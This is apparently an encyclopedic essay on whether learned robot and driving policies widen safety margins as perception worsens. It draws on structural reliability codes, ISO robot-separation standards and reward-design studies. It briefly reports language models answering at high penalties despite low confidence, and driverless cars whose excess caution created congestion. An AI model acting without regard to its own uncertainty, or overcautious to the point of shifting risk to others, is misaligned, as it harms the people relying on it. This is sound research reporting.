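# Do learned policies keep appropriate safety margins when their perception is uncertain?

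## What it means for a learned policy to have the right safety margin

A safety margin is the distance, time, strength or confidence that separates a chosen action from the point of failure. A bridge designer leaves a margin between the heaviest traffic she expects and the load that would break the deck. A driver leaves one behind the car in front, and a longer one in fog. Machines that learn their behaviour from data also leave margins, but usually nobody has chosen their size. It is an open empirical question whether those margins grow when the machine's sensing gets worse.

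Suppose a robot arm reaches past a pillar, passing 4 cm from where its sensors place the pillar's surface. If the sensor error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the arm will hit the pillar about once in 44 passes. The same 4 cm gives about one collision in 30,000 passes if the standard deviation is 1 cm, and about one in six if it is 4 cm. A fixed buffer, meaning a margin that stays the same whatever the current uncertainty, is therefore too wide when uncertainty is low and too narrow when it is high. An adaptive margin grows and shrinks with the uncertainty.

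Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, built nearly this case in simulation. An arm reaches past two pillars that drift at random by up to 15 mm to either side. The controller receives neither their current position nor their thickness. The arm learned its clearance in training rather than having it set by hand. When training penalised only collisions, the tip of the arm passed 9.6 mm from the pillar's surface on average. When Hao added a penalty for coming within 80 mm of a pillar, the clearance rose to 47.9 mm.

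### Policies and beliefs

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. For Hao's arm, it is a neural network that turns nine numbers (the tip's position, its velocity and the goal) into a small movement. Reinforcement learning finds such a rule by trial and error. The arm tries a movement, a reward function scores the result, and training adjusts the network to raise the expected total score. Imitation learning instead trains the network, without a reward function, to reproduce a demonstrator's movements, such as those of a technician who has steered the arm past the pillar a few hundred times.

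The arm's task is partially observable because its observations leave out or get wrong parts of the true state of the world, such as where the pillar now stands. The best an agent can do is keep a belief, a probability distribution over the possible true states given everything observed so far. *Generalized Object Search* (2023), a work on robots that look for objects they cannot yet see, writes the belief as $b_t(s) = \Pr(s \mid h_t)$, where $s$ is a state and $h_t$ is the history of actions and observations up to time $t$. The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each new reading. If the arm starts with no idea where the pillar is and takes two independent readings, each with a standard deviation of 2 cm, its belief about the pillar's position has a standard deviation of about 1.4 cm.

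In the classical theory, which *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) surveys, a policy takes the belief as its input, so the safety margin can depend directly on how uncertain that belief is. Learned networks often take the raw observation instead. Hao's network has no memory and no view of the pillars, so it cannot form a belief about where they have drifted, and any margin it keeps must already be in its weights before the arm moves. A network with a camera and a memory could do better and behave as if it held a belief, but one has to observe its behavior to find out whether it does.

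### What a policy can be wrong about

Perceptual uncertainty is error in what the agent senses about the present state, such as noise, an obstruction in front of the camera, or an object the detector missed. Model error is error in what the agent has learned about how the world works, and it is largest in situations unlike its training. The drifting pillar is a case of perceptual uncertainty. But every pillar in Hao's training had a radius of 30 mm, and the network learned that size as a constant, so a 55 mm pillar exposes a model error. The two often occur together. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time. The snow changes how the road looks, which makes perception less reliable, and it reduces the tyres' grip, so what the car has learned about braking is wrong.

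Uncertainties also differ in whether more information could remove them. A person about to roll a die is unsure which number will come up, and no amount of study will change that. This is usually called aleatoric uncertainty. The same person may also be unsure whether the die is loaded. This is epistemic uncertainty, which textbooks often define as the part that more data would remove.

That definition needs a qualification that is important for safety. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which a hidden coin flip determines every outcome in one region of the input space and has no effect in another. If all the training data come from the region where the coin has no effect, even a billion examples leave the learner as ignorant about the other region as before, while a single observation from there would remove that ignorance. Likewise,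 a policy can't learn how thick the next pillar will be from a million passes by 30 mm pillars. Young also shows that a common test for ignorance can fail here. Engineers train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign of insufficient data, but under some training regimes the networks converge on the same answer while the ignorance remains.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and argue that the two terms are too coarse to cover everything researchers use them to mean. They define uncertainty in terms of a decision, as the loss an agent still expects, by its own beliefs, after choosing the best available action. With a squared-error loss, this is the ordinary variance; other losses give other measures. The same belief about the pillar can therefore amount to more uncertainty for an arm carrying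 a full glass than for one carrying a block of foam.

### Confidence and what it leaves out

Many learned systems attach a confidence to what they do. The standard check is calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches the rate of success. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply it to robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. A well-calibrated policy should complete about 80% of the trials on which its confidence is 80%. Zollo and Zemel took confidence from the probabilities that the policies assigned to their chosen actions and compared it with outcomes in simulated household tasks. The size of the calibration error depended on the model. In the policies they followed through a task, calibration improved until about the midpoint and then levelled off or got worse again.

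The late decline occurs because the policy may still give a high probability to its next movement after a failure has become irreversible, when a sound estimate of success should fall to nearly zero. *CalVLA* (2026) describes the same problem in robots that keep producing confident actions after a missed grasp. It attributes the problem to training, since copying a demonstrator's movements does not teach a model whether those movements will succeed.

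Good calibration also guarantees less than it seems to. A robot that completes 80% of its trials and reports 80% before every one is perfectly calibrated, but those reports don't help its operators tell which trials will fail. Calibration describes only the reported probabilities, whereas a safety margin is part of how the robot behaves, and behaviour can change a lot when the probabilities barely change. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) found that presenting evidence more richly to language models raised the rate at which they committed to a decision by 48 percentage points, while their stated probabilities moved only about 3 points further from 50%.

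### Four tests of a learned margin

Since neither a policy's internal state nor its reported confidence settles the matter, the tests have to look at the margin itself.

1. The training-noise test: does the average margin rise when training is noisier?
2. The moment-to-moment test: does the margin change with the current uncertainty, within a single run?
3. The novelty test: does the margin widen for errors that the policy never met in training?
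4. The stakes test: does the margin widen when failure costs more?

A policy can pass the training-noise test and fail the moment-to-moment test because taking the same wider path on every pass is a good response to sensors that are unreliable on average. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, trained simulated cars to follow traffic along a 150-metre road while other vehicles sometimes vanished from the car's view. An agent trained on faultless perception always crashed when only the car directly ahead went missing. In trials that mixed clear and faulty views, an agent trained with the faults kept an average gap of 38 m, compared with 23 m for the agent trained on faultless perception, but it had no signal indicating which views to trust.

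Another agent in the same study received a flag identifying the current fault. In a sample run, it closed to between 10 and 15 m when the flag indicated that only the car *behind* was missing from view, and it dropped back, rather slowly, when a car ahead was missing. This agent adapted from moment to moment, but it finished 33% of the mixed trials, compared with 58% for the agent without the flag.

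The flag had one slot for each of the four faults used in training. It had no slot for any other kind of fault, such as a phantom car, so the result doesn't show how the policy would handle a new one. Mohammedalamen and colleagues show that a network can fail almost completely to act cautiously on unfamiliar inputs. They trained one on handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for naming the digit and a guaranteed 0.25 for an action that amounts to asking for help. When they then showed it pictures of clothing, it took the safe action less than 2% of the time and otherwise kept guessing digits.

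Collision counts can miss a failure of the novelty test. When the radius of Hao's pillars increased from 30 to 55 mm, the policy with the proximity penalty still reached its goal without a collision in 89% of episodes, while the success rate of the policy with only the collision penalty fell from 92% to under 10%. But the policy with the proximity penalty did not change its path, so its clearance shrank by the full 25 mm, from 47.9 to 22.9 mm. A large fixed buffer can prevent collisions after some unexpected changes, but not after one larger than the buffer. A conventional planner that had access to the pillars' size and position kept a clearance of about 49 mm throughout.

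A policy that is cautious around unfamiliar objects may not adjust its caution to how bad a failure would be. It might keep the same distance from a strange object whatever it is carrying. A system that answers questions can widen its margin by abstaining, which means declining to answer or stopping to ask. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave language models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of $\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 99% for a penalty of 100. The models they tested, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, answered almost as often at the highest penalty as at the lowest.

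Wang and colleagues stated the stakes at the moment of decision. Hao instead raised them during training, by increasing the collision penalty. A penalty 25 times larger left the clearance almost unchanged, at 9.9 mm. With a penalty 50 times larger, the clearance averaged 17.3 mm but varied widely between training runs.

### Why too much caution also fails

An appropriate safety margin needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. If more margin always counted as better, a robot that never moves would do well on any of the four tests, because it never collides. Grabowsky and colleagues' agent without the flag came close to this extreme. When every other vehicle disappeared from its view, it spent an average of 7,415 of its 7,500 time steps on the road and covered 46 of the 150 metres.

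Roboticists call the extreme form of excessive caution the freezing robot problem, in which a planner in a dense enough crowd judges every way forward unsafe and the robot stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) points out that performance suffers well before the robot stops. It cites one experiment in which performance dropped threefold at crowd densities lower than those at which robots froze in another experiment.

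Excess caution can also shift risk to other people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, treating them as four-way stops and sometimes asking for confirmation before going ahead. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution", and the spike in requests created a backlog that added to congestion on streets that emergency vehicles needed. Waymo responded with an update meant to make the cars cross such junctions more decisively.

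A policy's safety margin should be in proportion to its uncertainty, so it can be too large as well as too small. *Learning Resilient Behaviors for Navigation Under Uncertainty* (2019) tested the same navigation network with no uncertainty estimate, with the estimate its predictor produced, and with that estimate doubled. Without an estimate, the robot headed straight for its goal regardless of the risk. With the original estimate, it preferred safer areas but was somewhat less efficient. With the doubled estimate, it hesitated at the entrance to a narrow corridor and never went in.

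A safety margin can vary widely without being proportionate to uncertainty. In *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation*, Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a system that scores candidate paths for an indoor robot. The system adds a learned amount to a minimum clearance of 10 cm. It reached the goal in 235 of 300 simulated episodes, against 213 for a comparable system with a fixed rule. The learned amount shrinks in tight corridors and grows in open rooms. It depends on the distance to nearby obstacles, how quickly that distance changes and how far along the path the robot is. None of these inputs measures how noisy the camera is at that moment, and the system's response to uncertain perception remains untested.

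The right safety margin depends on how bad a collision would be and how bad a detour would be, and one can calculate the best margin once both are quantified. Hao's safer policy gained its clearance by taking a path about 19% longer. Someone has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile, and structural engineers make this kind of decision explicitly by setting a target reliability before they size anything.

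## How engineering codes size a safety margin

An engineer designing a beam does not know exactly how strong it will be or how heavy a load it will carry. Two beams made to the same drawing break at different loads, and nobody can predict how heavy the worst snowfall of the next fifty years will be. Structural codes, the published rules that designers follow, specify how much extra strength is required to allow for this uncertainty.

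### The reliability index

Call the beam's strength $R$ and the load on it $S$. The beam fails if $S$ exceeds $R$. Suppose that the two are independent and that each follows a bell curve, with means $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ and standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_S$. The difference $R - S$ then follows a bell curve as well. Its mean is $\mu_R - \mu_S$ and its variance is $\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2$, since independent errors accumulate even when one quantity is subtracted from the other. The reliability index, $\beta$, is the number of standard deviations between the expected difference and zero, the point where failure begins:

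$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2}}$$

The probability of failure is $\Phi(-\beta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The robot arm that passed 4 cm from a pillar with a sensor error of 2 cm had a $\beta$ of 2, which corresponds to one collision in 44 passes. Structural engineers aim for a much higher $\beta$. The central target in Europe is 3.8, or about one failure in 14,000.

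The formula also works in reverse, from a target to a required strength. Take a mean load of 100, a load deviation of 15 and a target of 3.8. A stronger beam usually has more scatter in absolute terms, so engineers state the scatter as a coefficient of variation $V$, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The required mean strength then solves

$$(\mu_R - 100)^2 = 3.8^2\,(V^2\mu_R^2 + 15^2).$$

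If strength varies by 10%, the average strength must be 193, or about 1.93 times the average load. If strength varies by 20%, the ratio is about 4.37. Doubling the scatter makes the margin above the average load 3.6 times as large, because raising the average strength also raises the scatter. A designer who switched to the more variable material but kept the ratio of 1.93 would have a $\beta$ of about 2.2, or one failure in 80.

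Part of this steep rise comes from the bell curve, which gives negative strengths a small probability. Engineers often model strength with a lognormal distribution instead, which excludes negative values (Sørensen, 2002, *Optimal, reliability-based code calibration*). If both strength and load are lognormal, with the same means and scatter as before, the required ratios become 1.97 at 10% scatter and 2.59 at 20%. Switching to lognormal curves hardly changes the required strength at 10% scatter, but lowers it by about 40% at 20%. Engineers can rarely use data to decide between the two curves, because they differ most in the far tail, where there are few observations.

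### Partial safety factors

Designers seldom calculate $\beta$ for a beam. They check an inequality:

$$\frac{R_k}{\gamma_M} \ge \gamma_G G_k + \gamma_Q Q_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the characteristic strength, a value that typically only 5% of pieces fall below. $G_k$ is the permanent load, such as the structure's own weight. $Q_k$ is the variable load from snow, wind, traffic or occupants, usually set at a level that the year's highest load has a 2% chance of exceeding. The three $\gamma$ terms are partial safety factors, which multiply the loads and divide the strength. A code committee sets them so that designs reach the target $\beta$.

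The Eurocodes, the common European design standards, recommend multiplying permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads by 1.5. A beam that carries a permanent load of 60 and a variable load of 40 therefore needs a design strength of $1.35 \times 60 + 1.5 \times 40 = 141$. If the material factor is 1.5, the beam's characteristic strength must be at least $1.5 \times 141$, or about 212.

The margin on strength thus comes from both the cautious characteristic value and the factor it is divided by. The table combines them for four materials, using inputs from *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023).

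| Material | Variation in strength | Characteristic strength ÷ mean | Material factor | Mean strength ÷ design strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Glued laminated timber | 15% | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.61 |
| Structural timber | 20% | 0.71 | 1.30 | 1.84 |
| Concrete in compression | 10% | 0.84 | 1.50 | 1.78 |

Codes generally set larger safety margins for materials whose strength varies more, so timber has a larger margin than steel. Concrete is an exception, because its strength varies half as much as structural timber's but its margin is nearly the same. Part of the reason may be error in the design formulas, which Köhler and colleagues put at 14% for concrete in compression and 5% for steel in bending, but nobody seems to know for certain. *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* (Slobbe, Rózsás and Yang, 2022) reports that background documents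 and conversations with experts gave contradictory accounts of which uncertainties the safety factor for concrete covers.

### How a committee calibrates the factors

Calibration starts with a target reliability, and Vrouwenvelder's *Target reliabilities in codes of practice* describes the usual procedure for setting it. For each way a structure can fail, the code writers roughly assess the likely deaths and the economic and environmental losses. They then place the structure in a class and give that class a minimum reliability.

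Köhler's *Target Reliability II* sets out the cost calculation behind the target. The expected cost of a structure is the cost of building it plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure. Extra material raises the building cost and lowers the expected loss from failure, and the total is lowest where one more euro spent on strength reduces the expected loss by one euro. A reward maximiser makes the same trade when its reward penalises both detours and collisions. Köhler argues that economic benefit cannot determine how much a society should spend on saving lives, and adds a separate minimum based on what society is willing to pay to prevent a death.

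The international standard ISO 2394 gives the following one-year targets, which come from the monetary calculation.

| Relative cost of added safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Low | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Target failure rates range from about one in 1,000 per year to about one in a million. The targets are stricter when a failure would be more serious and looser when safety is expensive, so a severe failure that is expensive to prevent has the same target as a minor one that can be prevented at normal cost.

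The Eurocodes' central target for $\beta$ is 3.8 over fifty years, though Formichi (2025) notes in *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’* that national authorities may choose their own. The Eurocodes treat this target as equivalent to 4.7 over one year. A $\beta$ of 4.7 corresponds to about 1.3 failures per million, and fifty independent years at that rate give a total close to the failure probability for 3.8. But the years are not fully independent, because a beam that was built weak stays weak. Slobbe and colleagues note that this dependence would justify a lower one-year target, and that the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international expert group, recommends 4.2 for the matching class.

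Next, the committee chooses a set of designs to represent everything the code will cover. Slobbe and colleagues used 15,120 combinations of slab depth, concrete strength, reinforcement and load for a single concrete slab formula. They gave more weight to the mixtures of permanent and variable load that are most common in practice.

The committee then picks trial values for the factors and sizes each design to only just satisfy the code. To find each design's reliability, analysts replace the fixed characteristic values with probability distributions and calculate $\beta$. Some designs have a $\beta$ above the target and others below it.

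Finally, a computer adjusts the factors to bring the whole set as close to the target as possible. In Sørensen's formulation it minimises

$$W(\gamma) = \sum_j w_j\,\bigl(\beta_j(\gamma) - \beta_t\bigr)^2,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the reliability of design $j$, $w_j$ is its weight and $\beta_t$ is the target. This treats a design that is too weak as no worse than one that is too strong by the same amount. When Slobbe and colleagues penalised shortfalls more heavily, the best factor for their slabs rose only from 1.53 to 1.59.

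The committee also has to decide how many factors to use. A separate factor for every material and load would bring designs closer to the target, but designers would have more to look up and more chances to make a mistake.

### Concrete shear: a margin that follows model error

Slobbe and colleagues applied this procedure to two formulas for the diagonal cracking that can break a concrete slab without shear reinforcement. Engineers understand this kind of failure less well than failure in bending. The formula in Eurocode 2, the part of the Eurocodes on concrete, is an empirical fit to tests. The newer formula in Model Code 2010, from the International Federation for Structural Concrete, also accounts for strain in the slab and the size of the stones in the concrete.

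Model error was measured by comparing each formula's predictions with a large database of laboratory tests. The ratio of measured to predicted strength varied by 24% for the Eurocode 2 formula and 19% for the Model Code formula. Calibrating a factor for each formula to the same reliability target gave an optimum of 1.53 for Eurocode 2 and 1.36 for the Model Code. The Model Code factor was smaller because its formula predicted the strength of the same concrete more accurately. At equal reliability, that formula let designers count on about 13% more strength on average.

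Model error generally made up over 90% of the strength side's contribution to the risk of failure, so variation in the concrete and in the slab's dimensions had little effect on the safety factor.

However, the figure of 1.36 applies only to ordinary concretes. When Slobbe and colleagues included high-strength concretes, the optimal factor rose to 1.50, because the Model Code formula has an abrupt drop in predicted strength at a concrete strength of 70 megapascals, which has no physical basis. A formula can be more accurate on average and still need a wide margin if it models one range of cases badly.

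The current Eurocode 2 formula also appears to have too small a margin. The figure of 1.53 applies only if designers first multiply the formula's output by 0.85, a correction the published formula lacks. Without that correction, the factor would have to be 1.80, but the code prescribes 1.5. Slobbe and colleagues could not explain the gap because they could not establish how the original committee had allowed for model error. Their conclusion also depends on whether the tests in the database are typical of the slabs people build.

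### How closely designs meet the target

A code committee sets safety factors for classes of structure, so individual designs can end up far from the target reliability. Köhler and colleagues calculated the reliability index $\beta$ for 810 combinations of material, type of failure and load. Under the simplest of the three permitted rules for combining loads, the weighted average was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8. Individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to fifty-year failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 300,000.

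Part of the scatter arises because the same factor of 1.5 applies to wind, snow and the weight of occupants, although engineers can predict some of these much better than others. When Köhler and colleagues let each load have its own factor, the best values were 1.60 for occupants and furnishings, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow, while the factor for permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19. The standard deviation of $\beta$ across designs dropped from 0.46 to 0.24. Meinen and Steenbergen, in *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, recommend smaller changes in the same direction.

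Other studies also find wide scatter. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* finds that average reliability is somewhat above the target but that a non-negligible share of designs fall short. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) compared structural members under different countries' settings and found values of $\beta$ ranging from 2.9 for a composite floor slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. It judged the overall level good, partly because a whole structure is normally more reliable than any one of its members.

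The Eurocodes are being revised, but the recommended load factors remain 1.35 and 1.5. Formichi, who chairs the committee responsible for the basic rules, cites three reasons for caution from *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues: the theoretical basis for much larger factors is open to question, the existing factors have a satisfactory record, and a sudden change could be expensive. The revision adds a highest and a lowest consequence class, making five in all. The first generation of Eurocodes will lapse across Europe on 30 March 2028, according to NSAI, the Irish standards body.

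*A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) gives another reason to leave the factors unchanged. In several countries, the official wind and snow maps already overstate the loads. Once the calculation includes that bias, designs meet the target, and larger factors would waste material. This is a good argument for countries whose maps have this bias. But part of their safety margin then comes from the overstated loads, so a later committee could remove it by making the maps more accurate.

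Sørensen wrote in 2002 that calibration had been done mainly by judgement until ten or twenty years earlier. According to Slobbe and colleagues, most of the Eurocode factors for concrete came from expert judgement and from matching older procedures. Sørensen warns that when the probability models themselves rest largely on judgement, $\beta$ is useful only for comparing one design with another. The figure of one failure in 14,000 therefore does not predict how many buildings will collapse.

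The factors also do not cover mistakes. Formichi notes that the basic Eurocode makes no allowance for gross human error and relies on checking and inspection to catch it. For unforeseen events, the code separately requires robustness, meaning that the damage should not be out of proportion to its cause. The standard example of disproportionate damage is Ronan Point, a London tower block where a gas explosion in one flat in 1968 brought down an entire corner of the building. A larger load factor would have been a poor defence because the calculation did not include an explosion.

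### The distance between a person and a robot

Structural engineers size most margins once, before construction. A factory robot that shares its floor with people needs a distance that can change as both of them move. The usual formula comes from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published as ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016). Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give it as

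$$S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

If a person comes closer than $S$, the robot must slow down or stop. The table gives an invented example. The robot moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 s. In the last column, the robot moves at 0.25 m/s and brakes in 0.1 s.

| Term | What it covers | At 1 m/s | At 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | The person's approach at 1.6 m/s until the robot stops | 640 mm | 320 mm |
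| $S_r$ | The robot's movement before it reacts | 100 mm | 25 mm |
| $S_s$ | The robot's movement while braking | 150 mm | 13 mm |
| $C$ | How far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it | 200 mm | 200 mm |
| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | 50 mm | 50 mm |
| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty in the robot's measured position | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| $S$ | Total | 1,150 mm | 618 mm |

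The last two terms allow directly for perceptual uncertainty. If the sensor's position error grows from 50 to 150 mm, the required distance grows by the same 100 mm. The formula adds the errors in full, whereas the reliability index combines them as the root of a sum of squares, which gives less weight to the chance that both errors are large at once. The formula also has no target probability of failure. Most of the distance in the example guards against someone walking straight towards the robot until it stops.

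An installer may calculate $S$ once from worst-case values or let the control system update it continuously from measured speeds. Under the specification, $Z_d$ comes from the sensor's measurement tolerance, which is normally a fixed property of the device. A camera that gradually collects dust keeps the same $Z_d$ unless someone has built in a way to detect the dust and change the value. Under the moment-to-moment test, even a continuously updated distance responds to current speed but not necessarily to current uncertainty.

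The related standard ISO 13855 specifies how far a sensor's detection zone must extend from a hazard. The 2024 edition added position uncertainty and device measurement error, which the 2010 edition did not describe. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from the German accident insurers' association, applies the new rules to a sensor mounted above a robot, with a response time of 0.3 s and a position uncertainty of 50 mm.

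The required distance depends heavily on the smallest object the sensor can reliably detect. It is based on how much of a person's arm the sensor might miss, and it grows in steps. If the smallest detectable object is 55 mm, the sensor will detect an upper arm, so only a forearm and hand can reach in undetected, and the required distance is 973 mm. At 70 mm, the sensor can miss the whole arm, and the distance rises to 1,450 mm. Increasing the object size from 70 to 200 mm adds only another 130 mm to the distance, because a whole arm is already the most that the formula allows for.

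DGUV also warns against zones that are larger than necessary. In its studies, some operators kept well clear of the zone, while others walked through it whenever this did not reduce their production much. A zone that gets in the way of normal work gives people a reason to bypass the sensor, which could leave them with no margin.

The formal status of ISO/TS 15066 has recently become less clear. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for industrial robot installations, incorporates the content of ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) still describes the older specification as a complement to the new standard, and in June 2025 ISO marked it for revision in its catalogue but did not withdraw it. A designer starting now would work from ISO 10218-2:2025 and the revised ISO 13855.

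These formulas set the distance as if anything that approaches is a person. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a shorter distance for objects such as automated carts, because a collision with a cart costs only money. They tested thermal cameras that could detect a person up to 4 m away. Under their proposal, the margin would depend on how much harm a collision would do, but also on whether the system classifies the object correctly. If it mistook a person in thick clothing for a cart, it would apply the shorter distance to someone who needs the full one.

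*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses neural networks to locate people, then sets the robot's speed to the highest value that the safety rules allow at that distance. Because an explicit rule still determines the speed limit, an engineer can measure the network's position error and add it to $Z_d$. A policy trained end to end has no such term to adjust, and its margin depends on what the training rewarded.

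## What margin a reward teaches

Reinforcement learning pushes an agent towards the margin that earned the most reward in training. In a simple case, one can calculate that margin exactly and compare it with the margin a structural code would require.

### The margin that maximises expected reward

Take again the robot arm that reaches past a pillar. Let $m$ be the margin between the arm's path and the place where its sensors put the pillar's surface. Each centimetre of margin lengthens the path and costs the agent $c$ points, and a collision costs $C$ points. The sensor error follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the arm hits the pillar with probability $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$. The expected loss is

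$$L(m) = c\,m + C\,\Phi(-m/\sigma).$$

As in Köhler's cost calculation for buildings, the loss is smallest where one more centimetre costs as much as it saves, which happens when $c = (C/\sigma)\,\varphi(m/\sigma)$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. Solving for $m$ gives

$$m^* = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{C}{c\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}}.$$

The table uses a penalty of 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point per centimetre of detour. The last column gives the margin a designer would need to hold the reliability index $\beta$ at 3.46, the value the agent reaches when the error is 1 cm.

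| Sensor error $\sigma$ | Best margin | Margin ÷ $\sigma$ | Collision probability | Margin at fixed $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 3.5 cm | 3.46 | 0.03% | 3.5 cm |
| 2 cm | 6.5 cm | 3.25 | 0.06% | 6.9 cm |
| 5 cm | 14.8 cm | 2.96 | 0.15% | 17.3 cm |
| 50 cm | 102 cm | 2.04 | 2.1% | 173 cm |

A reward maximiser widens its margin when its sensing gets worse, almost in proportion to the error when errors are small, but it still accepts more risk. As the error grows from 1 cm to 5 cm, the collision rate rises from about one in 3,700 to one in 650. Each extra standard deviation of safety now adds 5 cm to the detour instead of 1 cm, so the agent keeps a margin of fewer standard deviations.

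Engineers make a similar concession. *Target Reliability*, a chapter of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety's model code, recommends a lower reliability class when load or strength varies by more than 40%, because the extra cost of high reliability becomes prohibitive. When both vary by less than 10%, it recommends a higher class, because the added safety costs very little. Unlike the committee's written recommendation, an agent's concession follows from two numbers in a reward function that the designer may have chosen for other reasons.

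The size of the collision penalty has little effect on the best margin, because the margin depends on it only through the square root of a logarithm. With a perception error of 2 cm, making the penalty 50 times larger widens the best margin from 6.5 to 8.6 cm. Doubling the error to 4 cm, with the original penalty, widens it to 12.1 cm.

If the error is zero, the best margin is zero, because a path that grazes the surface never collides and any extra distance only makes the path longer. Many simulators give the agent exact positions, so an agent can train in one for years of simulated time, under a severe collision penalty, without having a reason to keep a margin.

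When the error is large enough, the agent does best with no margin at all. As the error grows, the best margin rises until it equals one standard deviation of the error, which is 242 cm with the numbers above, and then shrinks. At that peak, the arm hits the pillar on 16% of passes. Beyond an error of $C/(c\sqrt{2\pi})$, or 399 cm, even the first centimetre of detour loses more points than it saves, so the best margin is zero. Errors that large are unrealistic for a robot arm, but a smaller collision penalty causes the same reversal within the range of ordinary sensors. With a penalty of 10 points, the best margin is 1.7 cm for an error of 1 cm, 2.4 cm for 2 cm, 2.3 cm for 3 cm and zero for 4 cm.

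A sensible agent would decline the task long before that, if it could. If it loses 100 points for not reaching the goal, then with the original penalty of 1,000, declining becomes the better choice once the error passes about 39 cm. Similarly, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis for buildings where the consequences of failure would be extreme compared with the cost of construction, and the analysis may show that the structure should not be built.

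### What published rewards charge for a collision

The formula gives a sound margin only if the ratio of $C$ to $c$ reflects what people care about. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked this for rewards that researchers had used to train simulated cars. They compared three outcomes: the car reaches its destination, crashes halfway, or never leaves its parking space. For each reward function, they calculated how likely success must be before driving scores better than staying parked.

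If a completed trip scores 1, staying parked 0 and a crash −9, for example, driving has a higher expected score than staying parked only when the chance of success exceeds 90%. On a 10 km route, that threshold amounts to one collision every 95 km.

Nine published reward functions allowed this calculation. Seven of them scored the crash halfway above staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for such a driver and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, to which real-world standards don't apply. All nine are research rewards from 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what companies put on the road today. They do show that a collision penalty can end up far from what anyone would choose on reflection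 when designers adjust it by trial and error, as all eight of the research teams who described their process to Knox and colleagues had done.

A low crash penalty lets an agent practice while it still drives badly. Such an agent will crash on most trips, so under a realistic penalty its best choice is to stay where it is. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or raising the penalty gradually until it reaches its true value. The second option seems sound to me in principle only if the penalty does reach that value, because otherwise the agent will learn a margin suited to a lower penalty.

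Raising a penalty also stops changing behaviour past a certain point. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by having copies of the same policy drive among one another. They gave each car its own penalty weight for hitting the edge of the road, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and supplied the weight to the policy as an input. Cars with very low weights left the road more often, but all cars with weights above 0.25 avoided the edge to the same extent.

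Those cars were trained with the exact positions of everything nearby. Their rewards penalised contact with the road edge or another vehicle and included a small bonus for keeping to the lane centre, but did not penalise near misses. Sisask and colleagues tested the policies on recorded traffic scenes and examined 56 failures. In 18% of them the car drove too close to the road edge and hit it, in 14% it swung its rear end into the edge while turning away, and in 13% it left too little room when passing another vehicle. Too little clearance therefore accounts for about 45% of the failures.

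Sisask and colleagues varied the tyres' grip and the steering response during training without giving the policy those values, so there was some uncertainty to guard against. Evidently, this was not enough to make the cars leave sufficient room at the sides. They conclude that a policy meant for real streets must train with hidden objects and detection errors.

### Cliff walking and the agent's own slips

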